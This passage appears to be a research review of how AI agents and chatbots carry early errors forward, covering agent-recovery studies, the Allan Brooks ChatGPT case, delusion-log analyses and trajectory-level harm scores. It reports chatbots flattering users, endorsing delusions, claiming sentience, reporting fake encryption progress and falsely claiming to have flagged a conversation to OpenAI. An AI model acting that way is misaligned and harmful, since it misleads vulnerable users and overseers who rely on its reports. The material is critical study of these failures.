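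Starting a new conversation without the old replies may be enough to stop an adviser's early mistake from influencing later advice. But an agent's record of its work can differ from the actual state of the world, and changing one doesn't change the other. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*.

Their first experiment used a planning task in which the agent had to look up the right entry for each open slot in a grid, such as a meal in a weekly plan. The researchers collected 319 situations in which an earlier model had entered something wrong, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over from that point. The wrong entry was always still in the plan, and only the record of how it got there changed. The researchers scored the agent by the share of the next open slots, usually three, that it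 filled correctly, counting the wrong entry as an open slot.

| Record given to the agent | Slots filled correctly |
|---|---|
| Original record, including the error | 50.1% |
| Original record and a note with no useful information | 50.6% |
| Original record and a note giving the error and the correct entry | 65.8% |
| Cleaned record, showing that the agent had made the correct entry | 43.7% |

Cleaning the record lowered the score by 6.4 points (95% interval 4.0 to 8.9). The cleaned record contained the correct entry, so the agent could have copied it into the plan, but the record also made this slot look finished. This can't fully explain the loss, because 4.1 points of it came from other slots, and Pakhomov and colleagues don't know why.

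The truthful note helped mainly with the slot it named, which accounted for 11.6 of the 15.2 points gained over the uninformative note. The truthful note gave the correct entry, which a real system may not have. In a separate test, a note that identified the error without giving the correct entry had no clear effect. Agents had at most 24 steps to finish, and 71% of the continuations used all 24, so part of the difference may depend on that limit.

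The second experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, and varied the apps' data as well as the record. The researchers stopped an agent just after it had changed a database, then set the record to report either success or failure. Separately, they either kept the change or undid it. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed the whole task.

| Record | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
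|---|---|---|
| Reports success | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Reports failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

Agents did better when the record was true, whether it showed success or failure. When the record falsely showed that adding a row to the database had failed, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when the record correctly showed success. In six of the eight models, the benefit of a success report clearly depended on the state of the database. However, the two reports differed in detail as well as truth, since the failure message included a statement that no data had changed, while the success message was often just a short confirmation.

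The researchers created these database mismatches themselves, but false records also arise without tampering. In the planning task, earlier models had marked 1,074 runs as finished, and in 393 of these the plan contained a wrong entry that the record listed as successfully set.

If an agent were buying the shop's advertising, deleting the failed campaigns from its record would therefore be a poor fix, because the bank debt would remain and the agent would plan the next purchase with a false picture of the shop's finances. A record that listed the $23,000 already spent, the $45 profit per customer and the mistaken verdict would be safer.

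### Restoring the record and the files together

Another solution is to return both the agent's context and its environment to an earlier point. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces software that saves the agent's context and workspace files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks a saved checkpoint and writes a summary of what it has learned. The software restores the context and files together, adds the summary, and lets the agent try a different approach.

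Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind, which lets agents rewind their work, on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden checklist of requirements. After every submission, the agent learned the first requirement it had not met. Without the ability to rewind, GPT-5.4 solved 62.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 mini solved 33.7%. AgentRewind achieved the highest final success rate with both models, ahead of continuing from the current state, restarting from the beginning with notes on past attempts, and having another model screen each action for safety. Agents that could only continue stopped making progress earliest.

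*Lost in Recovery* (2026) similarly found that agents operating a computer did better when researchers returned them to a correct earlier state instead of resetting the whole environment. But the researchers knew which state was correct, whereas an agent using AgentRewind has to choose for itself.

Going back is useful only if the agent then does something different. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it. AgentRewind's summary is meant to prevent this, but it can work only if the agent has identified what went wrong. Zhuang and colleagues' agents received a message from the checklist about an unmet requirement after every submission. The shop's assistant receives no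 such message and treats the first campaign as a success.

AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace. It could probably have saved the files that Gemini CLI overwrote while trying to move them, if they were in a workspace it was tracking. It can't undo network requests or the effects of outside services. For the shop, it could restore last week's budget spreadsheet but not recover the money spent on advertising.

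### Advising an agent to stop

An agent that stops in time may prevent further losses without undoing anything. Tewari's rule for choosing whether to repair a plan, replace it or give up depends on someone being able to judge how badly the plan is damaged. In *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, Vats (2026) tested whether a cheap second model could make similar judgements for an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

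The agent worked on terminal tasks. After repeated failures or repeated output, and at every tenth step, a controller chose whether the agent should continue, investigate, recover or abandon the task. When the agent wanted to finish, the controller could let it finish or have it verify its work. The advice was always a fixed message with no details about the task. The main controller was Jev 1.13, a small model built to choose between listed options. Vats compared it with no controller, fixed rules, a general-purpose small model and random advice, testing each setup on 21 tasks with three attempts per task.

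| Controller | Tasks passed | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | $0.177 |
| Fixed rules | 73.0% | $0.191 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.2% | $0.213 |
| Jev 1.13 | 73.0% | $0.206 |
| Random advice | 71.4% | $0.156 |

Comparing costs task by task, Vats found that Jev raised the cost by 19% (95% interval 2% to 36%) without raising the pass rate. Jev's judgements were related to whether runs passed. When Vats replayed the points where an unadvised agent had asked to finish, 96% of the runs Jev would have accepted had passed, compared with 79% of those it flagged as doubtful. But because most of the doubtful runs had also passed, asking for verification mostly made the agent recheck correct work.

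Controllers had the option to abandon a task, which could have saved money, but none used it in any of the 315 attempts. All 15 attempts at one especially hard task ran until they reached a time or spending limit. Of the 17 failures without a controller, 10 ended at such a limit, so a better controller would have had hopeless runs to stop.

Vats's test is too small to rule out a useful effect on success. The difference in pass rate between Jev and no controller could plausibly be anywhere from −11 to +13 percentage points, and 14 of the 21 tasks were easy. The cost result is firmer, since Jev was more expensive on 15 tasks. The test also suggests that a generic prompt to check or reconsider is a weak safeguard.

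### Do stronger models recover more often?

In the best recent test, stronger models recover more often from their own mistakes, but they still fail to recover most of the time. Earlier evidence was less encouraging about the benefits of a better model. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave agents 830 questions, each with at least two separate solutions, and a library of 4,450 software functions. The researchers disabled the first suitable function an agent tried, so the agent had to find another way.

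GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the Llama and Qwen models tested all became less accurate when this happened. Larger models answered more questions correctly overall, but size gave only weak protection against the failures. Agents also found it harder to form a backup plan when they had more functions to search through.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared how agents handled visible failures and wrong results that looked normal, such as a number altered by 20% to 60%. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the researchers had introduced none, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms. Instructing agents to check every tool result made no difference.

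Kraishan tested three pairs of models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, with one model in each pair set to reason at length before acting. The reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but they were no more likely to recover. In the running-total task, by contrast, reasoning removed the effect of earlier errors. The model in that task already had the correct numbers and only needed to add them, whereas Kraishan's agents had to recognize that the numbers themselves might be wrong. The shop's $120 is a quiet failure of this kind because it looks like an ordinary profit figure.

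Kraishan measures recovery by whether the agent reaches the same final state as in a run without the fault. This measure is noisy, because two faultless runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time. Removing a tool was the only fault that lowered recovery clearly below that level, to 39.9%.

Success on ordinary tasks can also hide poor recovery from faults. In *UndoBench*, agents completed 83.5% of tasks when everything worked. When *UndoBench* introduced faults into the tasks they had completed, agents completed only 46.7% of them.

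In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how agents recover from their own mistakes. They collected 619 failed runs by six models on office and personal tasks, many involving several apps. In one run, an agent auditing subscriptions invented charges at step 14 instead of reading seven real payment profiles. Fifty steps later, the false figures were in both a saved memo and a draft post, so correcting only the post would have left the memo wrong.

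The researchers identified the decisive error in each run and repaired any earlier, unrelated errors. They then had the same model continue from different points after the decisive error, without telling it that anything was wrong. The table shows how often each model completed the task.

| Model | Right after the error | 10 steps later | 20 steps later | 25 steps later | All starting points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
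| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.4% | 21.7% | 18.2% | 0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.9% | 21.4% | 0% | 0% | 21.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 17.0% | 10.3% | 6.3% | 0% | 12.0% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 7.4% | 4.6% | 2.6% | 0% | 4.6% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |

Models that solved more tasks from a clean start also tended to recover more often (rank correlation 0.89). The comparison may understate the strongest models' advantage. GPT-5.5, for example, solved 85% of tasks from a clean start, so its failures came from the tasks it found hardest.

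The zeros after 25 steps are less certain for the best models, because the published percentages imply that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3 had fewer than 20 such cases combined. A sharp drop is still plausible, since the agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, and after 25 steps the screen where the error happened was no longer in their context.

Finding the error was a large part of the problem. When the researchers told agents only that an error had occurred, recovery improved about a third as much as when they also said where it was. In 67% of attempts that involved several apps, agents never went back to the app where the error began. The shop's assistant would make the same mistake if it responded to disappointing sales by rewriting the advertisements without returning to the message where the owner mentioned $120.

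Further training on examples of agents finding and repairing errors also raised Qwen3.5-35B's recovery rate by about 10 points, but only in the first 15 steps after an error. Training it instead on successful runs raised its success rate on clean starts from 9.2% to 13.8%, but its recovery rate stayed at 0.35%.

Wang and colleagues' study of failed runs uses a simple model to show how much correcting errors could matter in a long task. At each step, an agent without an error has a 3% chance of making one. While an error remains, each step has a 5% chance of turning it into an irreversible failure. An agent that never corrects its errors has about an 11% chance of getting through 100 steps without such a failure. If the agent has a 25% chance of correcting an error at each step, its chance of getting through rises to about 64%. These rates are illustrative. In the model, old errors are also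 as easy to correct as new ones, whereas Hu and colleagues found that agents recovered less often the longer they had been building on an error.

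## Records of real users' long conversations

Some people have talked with a chatbot for weeks, acting on its advice and telling it the results. Their chat logs come closer than any experiment to showing the whole path from a first mistake to a serious loss. But the most detailed logs come from people who reported harm, so we can't use them to estimate how common such cases are or how much the chatbot contributed. Large samples of ordinary conversations suggest that severe cases are rare.

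### Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living near Toronto, spent about 300 hours talking with ChatGPT. He came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. The New York Times analysed his transcript that August, and DT Next republished the report as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), a later account, gives dates for many of the exchanges.

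The conversation began on 6 May with a question about pi. Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, considers this first endorsement the turning point. Until then, the replies had been fairly accurate and straightforward. ChatGPT told Brooks that he had "pierced the veil" 36 messages after the question about pi.

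The stakes then rose quickly.

| Date in May 2025 | What ChatGPT told Brooks | What Brooks did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | His remark was insightful | Kept talking past midnight |
| 8 | His theory was worth patenting | Planned a patent application and paid for a subscription |
| 15 | The theory had broken modern encryption, and he should warn the authorities | Wrote to the US National Security Agency, Canada's national police and others |
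| 17 | A security agency was probably watching him | Looked for agents outside his home and at his son's school |
| About 24 | The theory had decoded a signal from deep space | Contacted dozens of researchers |

By then, Brooks was spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT, barely eating, and doing his job badly enough for colleagues to ask questions.

He had doubts throughout and asked for a reality check more than 50 times. Around midnight on the first day, he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy". When he said that he hadn't finished high school, it replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. On 13 May, he asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-playing loop, and it assured him that the work was real. When he wrote a few days later that he must have lost his mind and needed human help, ChatGPT responded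 with compliments.

Contrary evidence had little effect because ChatGPT kept explaining it away. Its programs made little progress against encryption, but it reported success, and Brooks couldn't read the code. Almost nobody he wrote to replied, which ChatGPT took as a sign of how serious his findings were. When his brother suggested he was having delusions of grandeur, ChatGPT gave him reasons to think he wasn't. The shop's assistant misreads the campaign results in a similar way.

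Brooks gave up the belief with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini, but only on the second attempt. The first time, Gemini said if the theory were viable, Brooks would be a modern Einstein. ChatGPT agreed, and Brooks remained uncertain. On 24 May, he described the work more neutrally in a new conversation and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was right at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks spent about half an hour copying each chatbot's replies to the other until ChatGPT admitted the discovery was false.

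Asking a chatbot that had not taken part in the conversation was therefore not enough, because the wording of the question also mattered. The Times also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts of under 20 messages from the ChatGPT conversation and asked for the next reply. Both replied much as ChatGPT had. This suggests that the earlier messages influenced the replies and that the problem was not specific to ChatGPT. However, the test did not compare replies to the same message with and without the earlier conversation.

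After ChatGPT admitted the mistake, Brooks demanded that it report itself to OpenAI, and it said it had. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the full log and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely claimed to have flagged the conversation, according to Fortune (2025). Futurism reports that Adler considered this one of the most painful parts of the transcript.

### Nineteen users who reported harm

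In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined a larger set of such logs, containing 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Some users answered a public survey, while others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by AI. Of the messages with an identified model, 81% involved GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

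The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 53 codes for user and chatbot behaviour, then refined them to 28. A Gemini model applied the codes to every message, with the three previous messages as context. To check the labels, three people judged each of 560 sampled messages. The model agreed with the majority 77.9% of the time, but it tended to apply codes too readily. The table shows how often some chatbot behaviours occurred, averaged across users, and how many of the model's labels in the sample the majority confirmed.

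| Chatbot behaviour | Share of chatbot messages | Labels confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Gives the user or the conversation grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresents its own abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Dismisses contrary evidence | 2.7% | No labels in the sample |

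The figure for claims of sentience is therefore fairly reliable, while those for grand significance and misrepresented abilities may be much too high. The last row is the most relevant to unused contrary evidence but also the least certain. Even if 2.7% is accurate, it is a share of all chatbot messages, most of which probably had no contrary evidence to address, and it leaves out replies that silently ignored such evidence. In one case, a user discussing AI sentience cited articles and acquaintances' views as counterevidence. The chatbot dismissed them, then persuaded the user that discovering something secret had put them in danger.

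After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. Conversations also tended to last longer when the chatbot implied that it was sentient. Such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already attached to a chatbot may also talk longer and invite more affection. The analysis did not separate differences between users from changes within one user's conversations, and one person supplied 31% of all the messages.

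The most serious findings come from even fewer people. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to help in 56% of these cases. They expressed violent thoughts toward others in 82 messages, and the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. Only three users sent more than four messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and only two sent more than four expressing violent thoughts toward others. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

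The sample has no comparison group, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, the outcome they wanted to understand. Frequent affirmation can explain the delusions only if it is less frequent in other people's conversations. The AI in the charity experiment also affirmed most people's plans, with no sign that anyone became delusional. A useful comparison would match each of the 19 users with people who talked to an AI for as long about similar subjects and came to no harm.

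### How a false belief keeps going

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the same logs to study how the two sides of a conversation influence each other. They fitted a statistical model to 390,447 messages from the 19 users. In the model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later endorsements more likely. This effect fades with every turn, but it builds up if endorsements come faster than it fades.

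The table compares the four possible directions of influence. It gives strength in log-odds, so an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.

| Influence | Strength of one message | Turns until it halves | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
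| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message affected the chatbot strongly, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages was much weaker at first but lasted longer. It also built up more, because chatbots endorsed delusions more often than users did (28.6% of messages versus 15.3%). For a typical user in the statistical model, the average accumulated influence of the chatbot's own messages raised the chance that its next message would endorse a delusion from about 7% to 19%.

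This pattern fits experiments in which changing a model's earlier answers changed its later ones. It is also some of the best evidence from real use that a chatbot keeps relying on its own premise. Mehta and colleagues conclude that developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one.

The chatbot appeared to influence users too. The statistical model fit the logs much worse without that influence, which counts against the idea that chatbots merely echo what users already believe. But the comparison shows only that the chatbot's messages help predict the user's. If a conversation stays on one subject, such as AI sentience, both sides may keep making delusional statements without either causing the other's. The labelling method could also exaggerate the influence, because the labelling model was given the preceding messages and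 may have labelled neighbouring messages alike.

### How rare severe cases are

To estimate how often severe cases occur, researchers need conversations that were not selected for their outcomes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models screened the conversations and rated the relevant ones, so the researchers did not read users' messages. In a test set, over 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of a person's on a four-level scale.

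The study distinguishes the potential for harm from signs that harm occurred. For instance, a chatbot that confirms a conspiracy theory could distort the user's beliefs. If the user adopts the theory and ends a relationship because of it, the distortion has occurred.

| What the ratings identified | Share of conversations | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
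| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases of users handing over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI occurred in 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort users' beliefs, judgments or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

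These rates are per conversation, not per person. If someone had ten conversations a week, each with an independent 0.048% chance of showing an adopted false belief, they would have about a 22% chance of at least one such conversation in a year. The true share of affected users is probably much smaller, because the same people may account for many of the cases. The study could examine only single conversations, so it could not measure that share.

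The study probably missed some harm as well, because its ratings had to rely on what users wrote, and someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. Most users who showed signs of acting on distorted beliefs still held those beliefs. The study also found that users were more likely than usual to approve of conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, so users' own ratings are a poor warning sign.

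The records also contain some evidence of escalation. In most groups of conversations where Claude might have distorted a user's beliefs, the distortion grew as the conversation continued. When users handed decisions to Claude, their reliance was usually steadier, and they returned for instructions at each new step. But these findings come from summaries of groups of similar conversations, which did not track how much each user stood to lose.

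The rates are a poor guide to business mistakes like the shop's. On the study's scale, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is an example of mild distortion, so the $120 error might count as mild even if the owner eventually lost a house because of it.

### Who supplied the first premise?

In the Brooks case, the user and ChatGPT supplied different premises. Brooks supplied the idea that numbers might change over time. ChatGPT told him that this was a major discovery and that it had broken encryption, and those claims led him to contact the authorities. The shop owner likewise supplied the $120 figure, but the assistant treated it as profit.

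Moore and colleagues did not code who introduced each false idea. Their case summaries clearly show that the central idea came from the chatbot in 2 of the 19 cases. One user came to believe that they had invented a way to see the future after the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly. Another asked for mind-blowing insights, and the chatbot produced a new theory of physics that the two then developed together. Several other cases began with the user's own ideas, such as a plan for an invention. Many summaries are too brief to show who introduced the idea, so the number that began with the chatbot may be higher.

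The Claude study also suggests that the user often supplies the belief. In conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, Sharma and colleagues found that the most common cause was flattering agreement with what the user already thought, while outright invention by Claude was rare. However, automated ratings are better suited to detecting a dramatic conspiracy theory than a plausible error in someone's accounts. The studies don't show how often an assistant makes the first mistake when giving ordinary practical advice.

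### Do long conversations cause the harm?

People prone to delusions may talk to chatbots longer and also fare worse for other reasons. Long conversations would then correlate with harm even if their length did not contribute to it.

Suppose that 1% of users are vulnerable. Half of them have long conversations, compared with 5% of everyone else. In a given year, 2% of vulnerable users and 0.01% of other users develop a delusion, however long they talk. About 0.19% of people with long conversations would then develop a delusion, compared with 0.02% of people with short ones, a ninefold difference even though conversation length has no effect in this example.

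The available records can't rule out this explanation. In the Claude study, signs of harm became more common as users' vulnerability increased, but this could be because vulnerable people are easier to mislead or because misleading conversations leave people in distress. The two effects could also reinforce each other. Someone losing sleep over a supposed discovery may talk to the chatbot more, sleep even less and become more convinced.

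Experts disagree even about Brooks, who had no history of mental illness. Psychiatrist Nina Vasan read hundreds of pages of his conversation and saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She also considered his cannabis use significant because cannabis can cause psychosis. Brooks disputed that it played a role, saying he had used it for decades without psychological problems. His therapist, who began seeing him that July, did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

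A chatbot could also worsen a problem it did not create. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, Stevie Chancellor, one of the researchers who studied the 19 users' logs, says that AI can set off a downward spiral but does not create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions. The popular term "AI psychosis" obscures this difference. As the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* explains, the term isn't a clinical diagnosis, and it covers both people who develop new delusions and people whose existing delusions deepen.

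Researchers could replay real conversations to study the chatbot's role without putting anyone at risk. They would give a model the same user message with and without the earlier exchanges and compare its replies. The user would be the same in both versions, so the user's vulnerability couldn't explain a difference in the replies. This would show how long conversations change a model's replies, but not how those changes affect people.

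Changes to a product offer another test. In early 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT use information from a person's previous conversations. Toner points out that a new conversation may therefore no longer be a fresh start. Reports of delusions appeared to increase around the same time, but ChatGPT was also attracting more users and press attention. If OpenAI gave such a feature to randomly chosen users first, it could compare them with users still waiting, and the two groups would be about equally vulnerable.

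### What companies have changed

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline at first but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

OpenAI has since said that an updated version of GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in long and difficult conversations, according to The Decoder. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs into later conversations for a limited time. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to pay more attention to warning signs that build up gradually. In tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving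 suicide or self-harm and by 16% in those involving harm to others.

These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the starting rates for the 2026 tests. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. A rate already above 95% can't rise by half, so the 2026 tests must have been harder than earlier ones or measured something different. Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

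The 2026 changes also focus on suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A system focused on these risks would have detected little in Brooks's conversation for most of the three weeks, because he was talking about mathematics and encryption, and it would detect nothing in the shop owner's. Other measures might have helped Brooks more. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was adding reminders to take breaks during long sessions. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, said the company was trying to make Claude treat users' theories more critically and express concern about grandiose thoughts.

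### What the lawsuits allege

Edwards (2025) reports in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* that OpenAI's August 2025 statement followed news of a lawsuit by Matt and Maria Raine. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, whose allegations included dependency, delusions and suicide. The following month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against sycophantic and delusional replies.

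Brooks is also suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT drew him into a delusion and destroyed his reputation, Milton reported in March 2026. The transcript is strong evidence of what ChatGPT told him, but can't show what would have happened if ChatGPT had answered his first doubts honestly. When Brooks complained to OpenAI, a support agent wrote that the case revealed "a critical failure in the safeguards". That reply supports his account of how ChatGPT behaved, but doesn't establish that the company is legally responsible for the harm.

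## How to score harm over a whole interaction

An evaluator can approve every reply in a conversation and still miss the user's serious loss. A better score would compare how the user ended up with how they would have ended up if the assistant had corrected its mistake in time. Researchers have built most of the components for such a test, but nobody appears to have combined them to study ordinary advice.

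### Why every reply can pass

If the shop owner takes out the house loan and runs the fourth campaign, the four campaigns cost $53,000 in total and lose about $18,900. Stopping after the $2,000 test would have limited the loss to about $700, so about $18,200 of the loss was avoidable.

A judge who saw each reply alone would find little to object to. The judge would have to compare the replies with the results the owner pasted in to see the error, and then add up its cost across the campaigns.

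Small risks can also accumulate. If each reply had an independent 2% chance of being bad, a conversation of 50 turns would have a 64% chance of containing at least one bad reply (1 − 0.98^50).

Real turns aren't independent, because each reply depends on the earlier ones. If 2% of replies are bad and every conversation has 50 replies, the bad replies could fill one conversation in 50 or appear once in every conversation. The share of conversations with at least one bad reply could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 100%.

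Jamil and Schmitt (2026) provide data on this clustering in *TAF-MED*. They wrote 500 scenarios in which someone with a serious illness plans to treat themselves, asks which medicine to take, and then rephrases the question twice. They counted a reply as unsafe if it gave guidance the person could act on, such as a drug or a dose. The table compares the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply with the share expected if turns were independent.

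| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Any turn, if independent | Any turn, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 25.8% | 12.0% | 44.4% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 52.0% | 34.6% | 74.9% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 88.0% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 91.2% | 86.4% | 99.1% | 97.2% |
| All eight models | 26.4% | 63.0% | 53.1% | 87.2% | 71.6% |

All eight models had fewer unsafe conversations than they would have if each reply's safety were independent of the others, because unsafe replies tended to occur in the same conversations. Either some scenarios were harder than others, or one unsafe reply made the next more likely.

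The safety of the first reply was also a poor predictor of safety later in the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe first reply less often than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% against 33.8%). But among conversations that began with a safe reply, 96.2% of Gemini's later included unsafe guidance, compared with 70.9% of GPT-5.4 Mini's.

### Four scores for a trajectory

The simplest scores combine the harm from each turn. For the shop, the harm from a turn is the money lost on the campaign the assistant recommended in that turn. The other scores measure where the user ends up.

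| Score | Definition | Result for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Worst turn | The largest harm from any one turn | $10,700 |
| Sum over turns | The harm from all turns added together | $18,900 |
| Final state | The user's position at the end compared with the start | $18,900 worse off |
| Avoidable loss | The final loss minus the loss in a branch where someone corrects the premise at turn k | $18,200, if corrected when the test results arrive |

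The worst turn is a good measure when one reply can do lasting damage. In an example from *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a simulated 17-year-old discloses self-harm. GPT-4o's crisis-detection score averaged 6.76 over the conversation but was only 3.6 in the early turns, when the disclosure came. The average hides this failure because scores near the end were high. For the shop, however, scoring only the worst turn leaves out 43% of the loss, and the score would be the same if the owner ran the $30,000 campaign five times.

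A sum captures repeated harm, but it tends to grow with the length of the conversation and ignores the order of events. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a study of 56 conversations with ChatGPT, found that conversations with nearly the same overall intensity of a behaviour could develop very differently from turn to turn. In the shop example, the sum equals the final loss only because harm is measured in dollars. If a judge instead rated each reply from 0 to 10, four mildly flawed replies might add up to less than one rude reply.

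The final state includes the debt even if the assistant eventually apologises, so it is different from the final reply. In 495 of Jamil and Schmitt's conversations, the model gave unsafe guidance on the second turn and a safe reply on the third. A test that scored only the last reply would pass all 495, even though the person had already received the unsafe guidance.

But the final state also counts losses that nobody could reasonably have prevented. The $700 lost on the shop's test paid for useful information. Avoidable loss leaves it out by comparing two branches of the same conversation:

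avoidable loss at turn k = average loss without a correction − average loss with a correction at turn k

Both terms are averages over many runs, because a model may reply differently each time. The result is the amount a correction can still save, which shrinks as the owner commits more money. It is $18,200 if the correction comes when the test results arrive, $16,100 if it comes just before the $15,000 campaign, and $10,700 if it comes just before the house loan.

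Software engineers already compare branches in this way. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) returns a coding agent to an earlier turn, lets it try something else, and compares the final results. In one case, the agent's edit at turn 6 contained a typo in an error message, and the finished program failed its tests. When the agent made a slightly different edit at that turn, the finished program passed. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies a stricter version to search agents, removing one document from the results of one search and keeping everything before it identical.

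A branch can also show that no better choice existed. *WhatIf* (2026), a study of robots, calculates how much better the best alternative action would have done in the same physical situation. If the difference is zero, no action could have prevented the failure. For the shop, the equivalent would be an avoidable loss of zero.

Scoring whole trajectories takes more work and may not always be necessary. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a model scored mental-health conversations both as a whole and one exchange at a time, and the average exchange score closely tracked the overall score. Scoring replies one at a time may work well when the harm is visible in each exchange. But the study cautions that its exchange scores ignore how earlier context changes an exchange's meaning, and the shop's error is visible only in context.

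### Measures of revision

Loss alone doesn't show whether the assistant changed its mind, since an owner may stop for other reasons. Three measures describe revision directly:

- *Revision delay* is the number of turns from the first contrary evidence to the reply that withdraws the premise and the advice resting on it.
- *Flawed premises revised* is the share of flawed premises that the assistant withdraws after contrary evidence appears.
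- *Sound premises dropped* is the share of sound premises that the assistant wrongly withdraws.

The average delay before a revision can mislead because it leaves out runs that never revise. Suppose three runs out of ten revise, after one, two and three turns, and the other seven never do. The average delay is two turns, even though 70% of the runs failed.

*DeltaLogic* (2026) uses similar measures for logic puzzles. It changes one piece of evidence after a model has answered, then checks whether the model changes its answer when it should. Among puzzles the model had first solved correctly, *inertia* is the share of answers that should change but don't, and *over-flip* is the share that should stay the same but change. Qwen3-4B had 60% inertia and no over-flip, while Phi-4-mini had 20% inertia and 10% over-flip. Both models are small, and each result comes from only 20 puzzles.

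A third model in that test, Qwen3-0.6B, also had an over-flip rate of zero, but it answered "uncertain" to every puzzle after the change. An adviser could likewise avoid both kinds of error by never giving a definite answer, so a test should report how often an adviser gives no definite answer.

A test can score a model by subtracting the share of sound premises it drops from the share of flawed premises it revises. A model that drops every premise and one that keeps them all would both score zero. A model that revises 80% of flawed premises and drops 10% of sound ones would score 70 points.

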